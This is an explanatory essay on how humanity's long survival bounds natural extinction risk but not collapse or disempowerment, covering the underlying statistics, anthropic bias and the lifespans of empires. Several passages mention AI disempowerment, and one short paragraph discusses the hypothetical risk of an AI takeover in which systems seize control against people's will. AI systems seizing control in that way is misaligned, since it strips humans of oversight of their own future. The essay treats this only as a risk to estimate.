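# What humanity's survival record says about extinction, collapse and AI disempowerment

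## The outcomes at stake and the bound on extinction

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole treat this survival record as evidence about the risk of extinction. If each century had carried a sizeable chance of extinction, the species would very probably have died out long ago, so the chance per century must have been low. The record is useful partly because researchers can argue from it without listing the dangers. The argument covers the risk from asteroids and volcanic eruptions, as well as from natural hazards that nobody has discovered yet.

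In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculates how likely humanity would be to survive 2,000 centuries at different levels of risk. If the risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. If the risk were 0.1% per century, the chance would be about 14%. The survival record is therefore very strong evidence against a risk of 1% but rather weak evidence against a risk of 0.1%. A seminar abstract from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) in Cambridge gives the same two figures, putting the risk from all natural causes together at less than 1% per century and probably less than 0.1%.

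Extinction is only one way humanity's future could go permanently wrong. A war or an epidemic might destroy civilization but leave survivors. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might leave people alive, and even comfortable, but no longer in control of the world. Whether 200,000 years of survival should reassure anyone about outcomes like these depends on what the outcomes are and on exactly what the calculation bounds.

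### Four outcomes

Extinction is the easiest outcome to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. The paper distinguishes this from a state in which people are still alive but the population can no longer reproduce, because concluding that such a population will go extinct requires further assumptions about biology and technology. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) counts only premature extinction as a catastrophe. Humans will die out eventually whatever they do, if only because the universe will run down. It also wouldn't be a disaster in itself if humans evolved so far that biologists assigned their descendants to a new species.

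Civilizational collapse is the loss of government, large-scale economy and much of the population across a whole society, and it is global if it happens everywhere. Definitions differ on whether many people must die. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute defines collapse mainly by a large loss of cultural and technological development, and his *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) treats a large fall in population as possible but not necessary. On either definition there are survivors, and their descendants may rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki count a civilization as recoverable if enough capacity for a viable future remains or can return, even if its institutions and technologies are different. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a collapse without recovery, in which a catastrophe brings down civilization and also ruins the environment, so that the survivors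 and everyone after them live as foragers forever.

Disempowerment is a condition in which people are alive but can no longer steer their collective future. In the same conversation, Ord compares it to the position of chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but whose fate depends on what humans do. Disempowered people could be well or badly off. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that permanent disempowerment could coexist with material prosperity, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow displacement of people by AI, describes an "absolute" form in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks wealthy. People who delegate decisions to an official or a machine still have control if they can realistically take those decisions back.

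Lost potential is the gap between the best future humanity could have had and the best still open to it. The other three terms describe events, while this one measures how much is lost over the long run because of an event. Extinction removes everything that humans might still have done. The loss from a collapse might be almost zero, if people rebuild within a few centuries and go on to do whatever they would have done anyway, or it might be nearly as large as the loss from extinction. How to measure potential is disputed.

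The philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped these outcomes under one heading in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A disaster is endurable if the people affected can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

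Whether an outcome meets that definition depends mostly on whether the damage is permanent. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade, as endurable on the global scale because humanity could eventually recover, though he says such events would be horrible and, for many persecuted groups, terminal. An outcome can also qualify even if billions of people live through it. Of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life goes on, but humanity can never develop into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a far more advanced stage. In a "shriek", civilization reaches that stage but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable there. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization drifts gradually and irrevocably away from nearly everything of value.

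Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* In *The precipice* (2020), Ord explains the loss of potential as lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse, and divides catastrophes by what gets locked in. This may be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization is intact but has taken a terrible form with little or no value. Ord gave Fitch the example of a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and forces everyone else to live extremely constrained lives.

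Greaves explains why writers on the subject wanted a broader term than "extinction". People who analyse worst cases from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases are at least as concerned about similarly bad outcomes that humans survive, such as a permanent return to subsistence after a nuclear war, or a climate so damaged that Earth supports far fewer people for the rest of its habitable life. There are also philosophers who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, and even they are likely to want a word for a permanent global tyranny.

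| Outcome | Do people remain alive? | Is recovery possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No |
| Civilizational collapse | Yes, though perhaps far fewer | Often; it is an existential catastrophe only if global and permanent |
| Disempowerment | Yes, in want or in comfort | Sometimes; it is an existential catastrophe only if permanent |
| Lost potential | Yes, unless extinction is the cause | No, since the term covers only what is no longer within reach |

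Grouping extinction with other outcomes under one heading is convenient, but it makes them easy to confuse. The introduction to Ord's 2020 interview describes his one-in-six estimate as humanity's chance of "being extinguished this century". Asked about the figure, Ord says that it also includes an irrevocable collapse of civilization "or something similar". In the same interview, Ord makes the opposite slip when he sets out the argument from 2,000 centuries. He calls the hypothetical 1% a level of "existential risk", although the argument relies on the fact that humans are not extinct. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against confusing existential catastrophe with extinction, since humanity could fail to realise its potential even if the species survived indefinitely.

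### Deriving the bound

The technical version of the argument is only about extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a ceiling on the yearly chance that all natural causes combined would end the species. There are no past human extinctions to count, and adding up the risks from known hazards would be unreliable because each estimate would be shaky and the total would leave out unknown hazards. Using humanity's survival record avoids both problems.

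Their model has a single unknown, the hazard rate: the chance per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call it m, and suppose that it stays the same from year to year, which is a reasonable approximation to how long groups of species last in the fossil record. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m. The chance of surviving t years is (1 − m) multiplied by itself t times, and for small m that is almost exactly

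e^(−mt)

If m is one in 200,000 per year and t is 200,000 years, for example, then mt is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%. At twice that rate the chance is about 14%, and at ten times the rate it is one in 22,000.

The next step compares rates by how well they predict what in fact happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take as their baseline a rate so low, one in 100 million per year, that survival for 200,000 years was all but guaranteed. The relative likelihood of a higher rate, written L, is the probability it gives to the survival record divided by the probability the baseline gives. Because the baseline probability is 99.8%, L is for practical purposes just e^(−mt). To find the rate with a given relative likelihood, set e^(−mt) equal to L and take logarithms:

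m = ln(1/L) / t

For L = 0.1, dividing the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.30, by 200,000 gives a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000 per year. This equals one in 87,000 per year, or roughly 0.1% per century. Any higher rate makes the survival record at least ten times less probable than the baseline does. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this ceiling with "modest confidence". For near certainty, they set L at one in a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the rate is 6.9 in 100,000 per year, which equals one in 14,000 per year, or about 0.7% per century.

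The second standard is 100,000 times as demanding as the first, but it changes the bound only by a factor of six, because m depends on the logarithm of L. A record ten times as long makes the bound ten times as tight. The length of the record depends on when we count humanity as beginning. Fossils from Ethiopia support the figure of 200,000 years. Fossils from Morocco, with somewhat more primitive skull shapes, would extend it to 315,000. The record could also start earlier, at the split between modern humans and Neanderthals or at the origin of the genus *Homo*.

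| Start of the record | Length in years | Highest rate per century at L = 0.1 | Highest rate per century at L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossils) | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

For the whole genus, the yearly ceilings are one in 870,000 at L = 0.1 and about one in 140,000 at L = one in a million. The genus has survived for two million years, but some species within it, including the Neanderthals, died out. The tighter figures in the bottom row therefore bound the chance that the entire lineage ends, and they apply to *Homo sapiens* only if our species is about as durable as the lineage has been.

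L measures how well a rate predicts the evidence, not the probability that the true rate lies above the ceiling. Calculating that probability also requires a judgment of how plausible each rate was before seeing the evidence. In this model, the probability happens to equal L if every rate was considered equally plausible beforehand, and it is smaller than L if high rates were considered less plausible than low ones.

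Baum estimates the rate at about two in a million per year, or 0.02% per century, using a standard formula for the frequency of a failure that has never occurred, which is one divided by three times the number of periods observed. This is less than a fifth of the ceiling at L = 0.1. The two results do not conflict, because the ceiling is a level that the rate probably does not exceed rather than a best guess of the rate.

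### Checks against other evidence

The survival record is a single observation, and humans could make it only because they survived. This might make the past look safer than it was, a bias called an observation selection effect, which arises because some outcomes leave nobody to record them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this bias and find that it changes their figures little under most assumptions. They also use evidence that does not depend on human survival in the same way, starting with other mammals.

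The highest cited fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, meaning that between one and two of every million species would disappear each year. That is 0.18 in 100,000 per year, about a sixth of the ceiling of 1.2 in 100,000 for *Homo sapiens*. Other fossil work gives 0.4 per million for mammals of the last 66 million years. Estimates from molecular family trees are lower still, though other researchers have criticised the method. Humans may well be safer than the typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and eat a varied diet, although slow reproduction and large bodies sometimes go with higher risk. The comparison gives less support to the tightest bound, the ceiling of one in 870,000 (about 1.15 per million) for the genus *Homo*, because the highest mammal estimate is above it. A reader who takes that estimate as a guide should prefer the looser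 bounds.

The fossil record of hominins, humans and their extinct relatives, gives similar rates. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominin species is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossils. Under a constant hazard, those medians correspond to rates of roughly 0.11 and 0.07 in 100,000 per year, at most a tenth of the 200,000-year ceiling at L = 0.1. Some of these species probably died out because of competition from our ancestors, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe as an early case of extinction risk from human activity.

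Snyder-Beattie and colleagues next ask whether any known natural disaster capable of killing everyone strikes more often than the bound allows, which would cast doubt on their calculation. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the vast lava floods that geologists link to mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are rarer still. Supervolcanic eruptions, which throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, may be much more frequent. An older study estimated one every 1.1 million years, but a recent one estimated one every 17,000 years. The researchers say that this higher frequency exceeds their most conservative bound. By their own figures, an annual chance of one in 17,000 is slightly below that bound of one in 14,000, though far above the ceiling of one in 87,000.

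The bound still holds because an eruption of this size need not come close to killing everyone. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, took place 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humans, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. The evidence cannot rule out a short, severe catastrophe with a quick recovery. Still, Toba left so little trace in our nearest relatives that eruptions of its size probably don't routinely wipe out species.

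The last comparison is with mass extinctions. There have been five major ones in 541 million years, or less than one per 100 million years. Including 13 lesser episodes raises the rate to about one per 30 million years, still some 2,000 times below the most conservative bound. These comparisons could have shown that the bound was too low, though they don't measure the human extinction rate directly. Apart from the question about supervolcanoes, they are consistent with the bound by a wide margin, and the true natural rate may be well below it.

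### The limits of the bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their result to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Most natural hazards seem to meet this condition. Asteroid impacts are no more frequent than they were. Ord points out in the 2020 interview that humans spent about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years on one continent, where a change in the regional climate might have driven them extinct. They now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops.

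However, modern conditions have made some natural hazards worse. A disease that would once have died out in one valley can now spread by plane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound still constrains estimates of these risks. If natural disease now had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 on the most conservative bound, or at least 870 on the tightest, so most of the present risk would have human causes.

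The calculation is almost no help in judging wholly new dangers. If the hazard rate varies, the formula still works, with m as the average rate over the whole record. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction jumped to one in 1,000 in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons. That is about 14 times the most conservative ceiling, but over 80 years it adds only 0.08 to mt, so the chance of surviving the full 200,000 years falls by about 8%. No one could detect such a difference from the fact that humans are still here.

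Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that risks of human origin exceed the natural ones, and offer a rough illustration. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most conservative bound. Both inputs are guesses, and they concede that judgements about such risks rest far more on speculation than the bound does. AI is also a new risk, so the bound does not cover extinction by AI either.

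The other restriction is that the model measures only extinction. A year counts as survived if any humans are alive at the end of it, so a century in which every state fell and most people starved would count the same as a peaceful one.

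## Why the bound does not cover outcomes that people survive

If an event that kills everyone had a 1% chance of happening in each century, humans would almost certainly not have lasted 2,000 centuries. Suppose a different event with the same 1% chance topples every government and starves half the population, but always leaves survivors who go on to have children. It would have happened about 20 times by now, and humans would still be here. The same would be true if it had happened in every century. We therefore cannot infer from humans' survival how often such an event occurs.

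### Testing the argument

The argument starts from the premise that a record is evidence against a rate only if the record is less probable under that rate than under other rates. The extinction bound relies on the same premise, because the relative likelihood L is this comparison, so anyone who accepts the bound has to accept the premise. The survival record adds no support to the belief that civilizations rarely collapse, though people who hold that belief on other grounds may be right.

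The argument also assumes that a high extinction rate would make our existence very improbable, which the derivation of the bound shows when the rate is constant. The main objection is that only survivors can ask about the risk, so they would find a record of survival even if the world had been very dangerous. If that objection succeeded, it would weaken the bound on extinction but would not provide a bound on collapse.

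The premise most open to challenge is that survivable events don't affect humanity's survival record, however often they happen. This is exactly true only if such events never lead to extinction. If a collapse happened every century and one in a hundred led to extinction, humanity would almost certainly have died out by now. Our survival is therefore evidence against that combination, which puts a loose, indirect bound on how often collapses happen.

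Baum makes a similar argument about natural hazards. An asteroid big enough to bring down a civilization is presumably smaller than one big enough to kill everybody, and smaller asteroids hit Earth more often. Humans could therefore have survived 200,000 years of frequent smaller impacts even if such impacts pose a large continuing risk to modern civilization. Baum says researchers have to study the hazards themselves to find out whether the risk is in fact large. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord similarly says that the survival argument shows neither that risks of human origin are low nor that they are high.

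### From extinction to existential risk

Ord's own account of natural risk goes further than the bound allows. Besides labelling the hypothetical 1% an "existential risk", Ord says in the interview that total natural risk can't be much higher than about one in 10,000 per century, and uses this to support a low figure for natural pandemics. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020) takes the same step. It cites 2,000 centuries of survival as evidence that extinction by natural causes is unlikely, then gives Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for "going extinct or suffering irrevocable civilization collapse". This extends an argument about extinction to collapse as well.

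This slip in wording matters because Ord counts irrevocable collapse as an existential catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and dystopias, but it covers only scenarios related to extinction so that it can use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. That is harmless inside the review, but a reader who quotes a figure from it elsewhere may omit the restriction.

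Several further assumptions could justify extending the bound from extinction to the permanent end of civilization. One is that nearly all natural events that would end civilization for good would also kill everyone. This is doubtful for the hazards Ord discusses. He explains that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by throwing particles into the stratosphere, which cools the planet and shortens the growing season. A society that depends on harvests could fail under conditions that some small bands of people would survive.

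Permanent collapse may be too rare to matter if survivors nearly always rebuild. Baum defines w as the long-term loss from a collapse divided by the long-term loss from extinction. If w is close to zero, a low risk of extinction is most of what a person concerned with the distant future needs to know, but if w is large, the survival record leaves out much of the danger. Baum reports that Bostrom and Ord briefly argue that a full recovery is very likely in most cases, and that a more detailed 2019 analysis by Baum and colleagues was less optimistic. We cannot settle this from the survival record, because for most of it there was no civilization to rebuild.

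A better defence of Ord's step applies to only one route to permanent collapse, a ruined environment. If a natural disaster in the past 200,000 years had permanently made Earth unfit for farming, civilization could never have arisen. Civilization did arise, so no such disaster took place, and the full 200,000 years count as evidence about that route. They are not evidence about routes that do not involve a ruined environment, such as survivors losing the knowledge needed to rebuild, or finding that their predecessors have used up the fuel that was easy to dig.

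### Exposure time

The relevant length of record for any outcome is its exposure time, the years during which that kind of event could have happened and would have been noticed. For extinction, this is the whole life of the species. For the collapse of civilization, it is at most the roughly 10,000 years that Baum says civilization in any form has existed, since a society without cities or states cannot lose them. Baum adds that modern global civilization is radically different from most of what came before it.

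A hazard may be much older than people's exposure to it, as with solar storms. One in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates cited by Baum put storms of that size at one every 100, 150 or 500 years. If those rates held throughout human history, people have lived through between 400 and 2,000 such storms, nearly all of them harmless because there were no wires to damage. A comparable storm today might cause trillions of dollars in damage and take several years to repair. Baum found no study that treats collapse as a likely result, but also none that examines the question explicitly. Storms stronger than the 1859 one struck in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, but nobody had a power grid then, so 200,000 years of survival is almost no evidence of how a society that depends on electricity would cope with one.

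The second half of the definition, that the event would have been noticed, also shortens the record. A disease that wiped out one isolated population 100,000 years ago might have left no trace for archaeologists, but today it could spread everywhere. Baum also mentions a pandemic that leaves many survivors with lasting neurological damage. It could threaten a society that needs many skilled workers, but if the damage was not inherited, we could not detect an ancient outbreak now. Early humans may have gone through such outbreaks repeatedly.

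Once the exposure time is known, the formula for the extinction bound works for any other event that has not yet happened. The highest yearly rate m at L = 0.1 is ln(10)/t, where t is now the exposure time. The exact chance per century is 1 − e^(−100m). When m is small, 100m is a fair approximation, but with short records it gives numbers above one.

| Length of a record without the event | Example of what the record might cover | Highest chance per century at L = 0.1 | Highest chance per century at L = one in a million |
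|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Existence of *Homo sapiens* | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 years | Farming | 2.3% | 13% |
| 5,000 years | Cities and states | 4.5% | 24% |
| 80 years | Nuclear weapons | 94% | Almost 100% |

The table is based on the assumption that the event has never happened. That is reasonable for a simultaneous collapse of every society on Earth, but false for the fall of single states, which has happened many times. The rows also treat all years in a period alike. A farming village 9,000 years ago and a modern city differ so much that the older years may deserve little weight, and giving them less weight would raise the ceiling.

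These are ceilings, and a high ceiling is not evidence of a high risk. The 94% in the last row is the highest risk of disaster that the record does not exclude, not a forecast. Best guesses from a short record have a similar problem. Baum applies the formula for failures that have never occurred to the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and 2022, and gets about 0.4% per year, or roughly 35% per century. This is much higher than the figure for natural extinction only because 77 years is much shorter than 200,000. The formula depends only on the length of the record, so it would give the same answer for any invention of 1945 that had not ended the world by 2022.

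The record for advanced AI is even shorter. Five years without an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive control against the will of the people they displace, give an upper bound of 37% per year at L = 0.1. Even if the true chance had been 10% per year, there would have been a 59% chance of no takeover in those five years. The five years may not count as exposure at all. If the systems of that period were too weak to take over, the absence of a takeover is not evidence about the risk from systems that could. The hazard also changes with each new generation of systems, so a constant rate is a poor approximation here, though a fair one for asteroids.

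### Supervolcanoes

Supervolcanic eruptions are a good example of the difference between the two kinds of record, because geologists can roughly estimate how often they occur. In the University of Bristol's *Time between world-changing volcanic super-eruptions less than previously thought*, the statistician Jonathan Rougier gives a best guess of one every 17,000 years, with a range from 5,200 to 48,000. Such an eruption could cover a continent with ash and disturb the weather for decades. The two most recent occurred between 20,000 and 30,000 years ago, before anyone farmed.

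By Rougier's best guess, about 12 such eruptions should have occurred during the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. Humans survived all of them, which is some evidence that a typical one does not cause extinction, though weaker evidence than one might expect. If each eruption had a chance x of killing everyone, the probability of surviving all 12 would be about e^(−12x), which falls to one in ten when x is about 20%. So at L = 0.1 the record rules out only extinction chances above roughly 20% per eruption.

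Ord's estimates imply a much lower figure. In the interview, Ord agrees that the chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about one in 200 per century. He says an eruption probably wouldn't kill us, because we have survived 2,000 centuries, and puts the existential risk at about one in 10,000. Together, these estimates imply a 2% chance that an eruption would lead to existential catastrophe. Our species' record is too short to lower the ceiling to 2%, even for extinction alone. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* is long enough if eruptions were equally frequent throughout, but it only limits the chance that an eruption would end the whole lineage.

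Civilization has never faced a supervolcanic eruption. If they come at random once every 17,000 years on average, the chance of none in 10,000 years of farming is e^(−10,000/17,000), or about 55%. At the two ends of Rougier's range, the chance is 15% and 81%. Another university page, *Volcanic super eruptions are millions of years in the making*, gives an interval of 20,000 years, which would make the chance 61%. Rougier says that we have been "slightly lucky" to avoid one since the last two, and adds that the gap does not make another overdue. The history of farming societies so far would look the same whether every supervolcanic eruption would bring them down or none would.

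Geology still gives an upper bound on the risk of volcanic collapse. If every eruption of this size ended civilization, the risk would equal the frequency of these eruptions, about 0.6% per century, or 1.9% at the pessimistic end of the range. Those figures do not depend on how long humans have existed. To lower the bound, researchers would need to know how a modern society copes with several failed harvests, and Baum notes that nobody has worked out how large an eruption would have to be to cause collapse.

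### Observation selection effects

People sometimes confuse the argument about survivable outcomes with the objection that survivors are bound to find a record of survival. Nobody can find in their own past an event that killed all their ancestors, just as a net with six-inch holes brings up only fish longer than six inches, however many small ones are in the pond. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate how likely observer-destroying catastrophes are.

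An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), sets out the same idea with two quantities, the chance that a catastrophe happens and the chance that humans survive it. Call these c and q. In any period, three things can happen: no catastrophe, with probability 1 − c; a catastrophe that leaves observers, with probability cq; or one that leaves none. Observers exist only in the first two cases, so the share of periods in which they find a catastrophe is

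cq / (1 − c + cq)

In an example from *Anthropic Shadow*, c is 50% and q is 10%. The formula gives one in 11 as the frequency that survivors would expect to find in their past, so the catastrophe is 5.5 times as likely as that frequency suggests.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examine whether this kind of bias undermines the extinction bound. They suppose that after *Homo sapiens* appears, the species must pass a further step before anyone can date fossils and estimate extinction rates. This step, which they call "observerhood", might be language, writing or science. They calculate the probability of a 200,000-year survival record, given that humans survived long enough to reach observerhood.

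In their simplest model, the step has the same chance of happening in every year. If that chance is high, the adjustment disappears. As it approaches zero, the relative likelihood of a rate m rises from e^(−mt) to

(1 + mt) e^(−mt)

This raises the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 in 100,000 per year at L = 0.1, and from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000 per year at L = one in a million. The bias stays small because survivors in a very dangerous world would have a much shorter record than humans do. If a typical species died out within 1,000 years, and becoming observers normally took a million years, the few lineages that managed it would have done so unusually fast. Their record would be about 1,000 years long, compared with about 200,000 years for humans.

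Two other models make early observers rarer, either by letting the yearly chance rise over time or by requiring several steps in sequence. With two or three steps the bias is larger but still limited, and it becomes severe only with many steps. A dangerous world, at the most conservative ceiling, needs about 16 steps to produce a typical record of 200,000 years, and the chance of any observers within the first 100,000 years is then below 0.02%. In the last model, observers appear only after a fixed time. If that time is 200,000 years, every species that asks the question has a record at least that long, and the record carries no information about the extinction rate.

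Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed wait implausible because chance plays some part in nearly every biological and cultural process. They also note that modern behaviour spread unevenly. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the wait was probably not fixed.

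The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was no bias to correct. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. That is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already lived that long. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had reached 100, the result would be strong evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks our position may be closer to the second case. In his view, humans' survival for long enough to become observers is itself evidence of low risk, and it is a mistake to assume that survival from the start, as the adjusted calculation does.

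Thomas makes the point with the 2019 model. The full evidence is that humans lasted 200,000 years and became observers within that time. Its probability is e^(−mt) multiplied by the chance that humans who survive that long will have become observers by then. That chance does not depend on the natural extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare one rate with another. This leaves the original likelihood and bound, even in the model with a fixed wait. The same reasoning applies to the example in which survivors see one catastrophe in 11 periods. A long history without a fatal event is evidence of a low rate, and this exactly offsets survivors' tendency to see too few events.

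The algebra looks sound. Thomas's claim that people on Earth should draw the same conclusions as a Martian who had watched human history from safety is more contentious. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how a person's own existence should count as evidence. In the interview, Ord calls the subject very confusing and says that some theories of it would create problems for the book. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the difficulty by using Earth's formation date. If cosmic disasters often sterilized whole regions, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but Earth formed rather late. The philosophical dispute has little practical effect on the extinction bound unless observers could arise only after a nearly fixed wait.

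Whichever side is right, the formula above shows how the possible bias depends on the outcome. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance per period and observers always survive it (q = 1), they will find it in about 10% of past periods, so the record does not understate the risk. They will find it in about 5% of past periods if q is 50%, and in none if q is zero.

Disempowerment is normally at the first extreme, because people who have lost control of their future can still know it, write it down and count earlier cases. A ruler who burned archives or banned research could hide some of the evidence, so the effect may be slightly above zero. Collapse lies between disempowerment and extinction, where the effect is total. If a collapse ends science for thousands of years, nobody will compile statistics during that time, although later scholars may dig up the ruins.

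The survival record fails to bound disempowerment or collapse because people survive those outcomes, not because of selection effects. If historians find no worldwide collapse in 10,000 years of farming, they can take that absence mostly at face value, but the record is short.

### The indirect bound

The best reply to the whole argument is that people do not reliably survive survivable catastrophes. A collapse may leave scattered groups who then starve, or who die in the next epidemic. Suppose that a type of catastrophe happens at a yearly rate c, and that each one has a probability p of ending in extinction. It then causes extinctions at a rate of c multiplied by p. That cannot exceed m, the ceiling on extinction from all causes together, so

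c ≤ m / p

If p were 100%, the catastrophe would simply be extinction and the original bound would apply. As p falls, the ceiling rises.

| Chance that the event ends in extinction (p) | Highest chance of the event per century, using m at L = 0.1 | Highest chance per century, using m at L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 11% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 68% | 99.9% |

How reassuring this is depends on p, which the most detailed work suggests is small. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* considers the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power and government systems for more than six months. Rodriguez thinks extinction within about a generation would be "exceedingly unlikely" if half the population had died but infrastructure and climate were unharmed, "very unlikely" if 90% had died and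 the climate had cooled severely, and "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99% had died. By Rodriguez's estimate, extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Much of the case rests on the number of separate groups. Rodriguez imagines eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same chance for each, it is 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that groups so large would be so fragile. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the danger if one drought or disease could strike them all. It is also discouraging that well-equipped European expeditions starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers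 lacked knowledge that had taken generations to build up. But between one and two billion people today probably live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects at least 50 million of them to have the skills and supplies to carry on.

Rodriguez covers only extinction that follows fairly directly from collapse. Survivors might also die out centuries later, after a second disaster, so the full value of p is higher. But it would have to be much higher to matter, because even at 1%, the conservative version of the indirect bound allows a 50% chance of collapse in every century.

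The indirect bound also requires that the event was possible throughout the record. If we count only the 10,000 years of farming and keep p at 1%, the ceiling at L = 0.1 becomes 90% per century. Calculating the ceiling directly from the absence of a worldwide collapse over the same 10,000 years gives 2.3%. When an event would certainly have been noticed, its absence is better evidence than the absence of an extinction that it would only sometimes have caused. The indirect method is useful mainly for ancient events that could have left no trace.

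Those events include the natural hazards themselves, which the method can constrain more than the table suggests. The relevant p is the chance that the hazard would have killed off humans at the time, when they were fewer and lived on one continent. If an asteroid winter of a certain severity had a 10% chance of killing off early humans, the chance of such a winter cannot be much above 1% per century at L = 0.1, whatever it would do to a modern city. This limits one cause of collapse. The limit is weaker for hazards that are less dangerous to foragers, and there is no limit for solar storms, which did them no harm.

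## How often states and empires have ended

Historians have dated the fall of hundreds of individual states, though none has described a worldwide collapse. Researchers can use these cases to estimate a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a chosen set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Here the reference class is past states and empires, and the event is state termination, the end of a state as a political unit. Termination can mean anything from a change of ruling elite to full breakdown.

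### How long states have lasted

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled. Their mean lifespan was 220 years. Many were short-lived and a few lasted very long, and Arbesman found that an exponential curve fits the lifespans well. On this curve, the share of empires still standing after t years is e^(−t/220). This is the same constant-hazard formula used for the extinction bound, with a hazard rate of one in 220 per year.

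Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the 41 lifespans, so the fit is easy to check. If the curve were exact, 37% of the empires would have ended within a century and 16% would have lasted more than 400 years. Of the 41, 14 (34%) lasted less than a century and six (15%) lasted 400 years or more.

With a constant hazard, an empire that has stood for a hundred years is exactly as likely to end next year as one that has stood for ten. Arbesman explains in *How long will America last* (2011) that the exponential distribution is the only one with this "memoryless" property.

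Forty-one is a small sample, and it contains nothing from the past 1,400 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test on 168 empires from the past five thousand years, using a database that economists built for a study of trade. The empires range from Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India, which each lasted about 2,000 years, to the short-lived Third Reich and Korean Empire. The mean lifespan was 298 years, or 277 without the few empires that lasted more than 1,500. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is 69% of the mean. In this sample, the standard deviation was 310 years and the median was 210, or 70% of the mean.

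Ciliberti also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the curve. The p-value was 0.71, so there was no significant evidence against the exponential, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the data follow one. The test was also lenient, because the curve's mean came from the same data.

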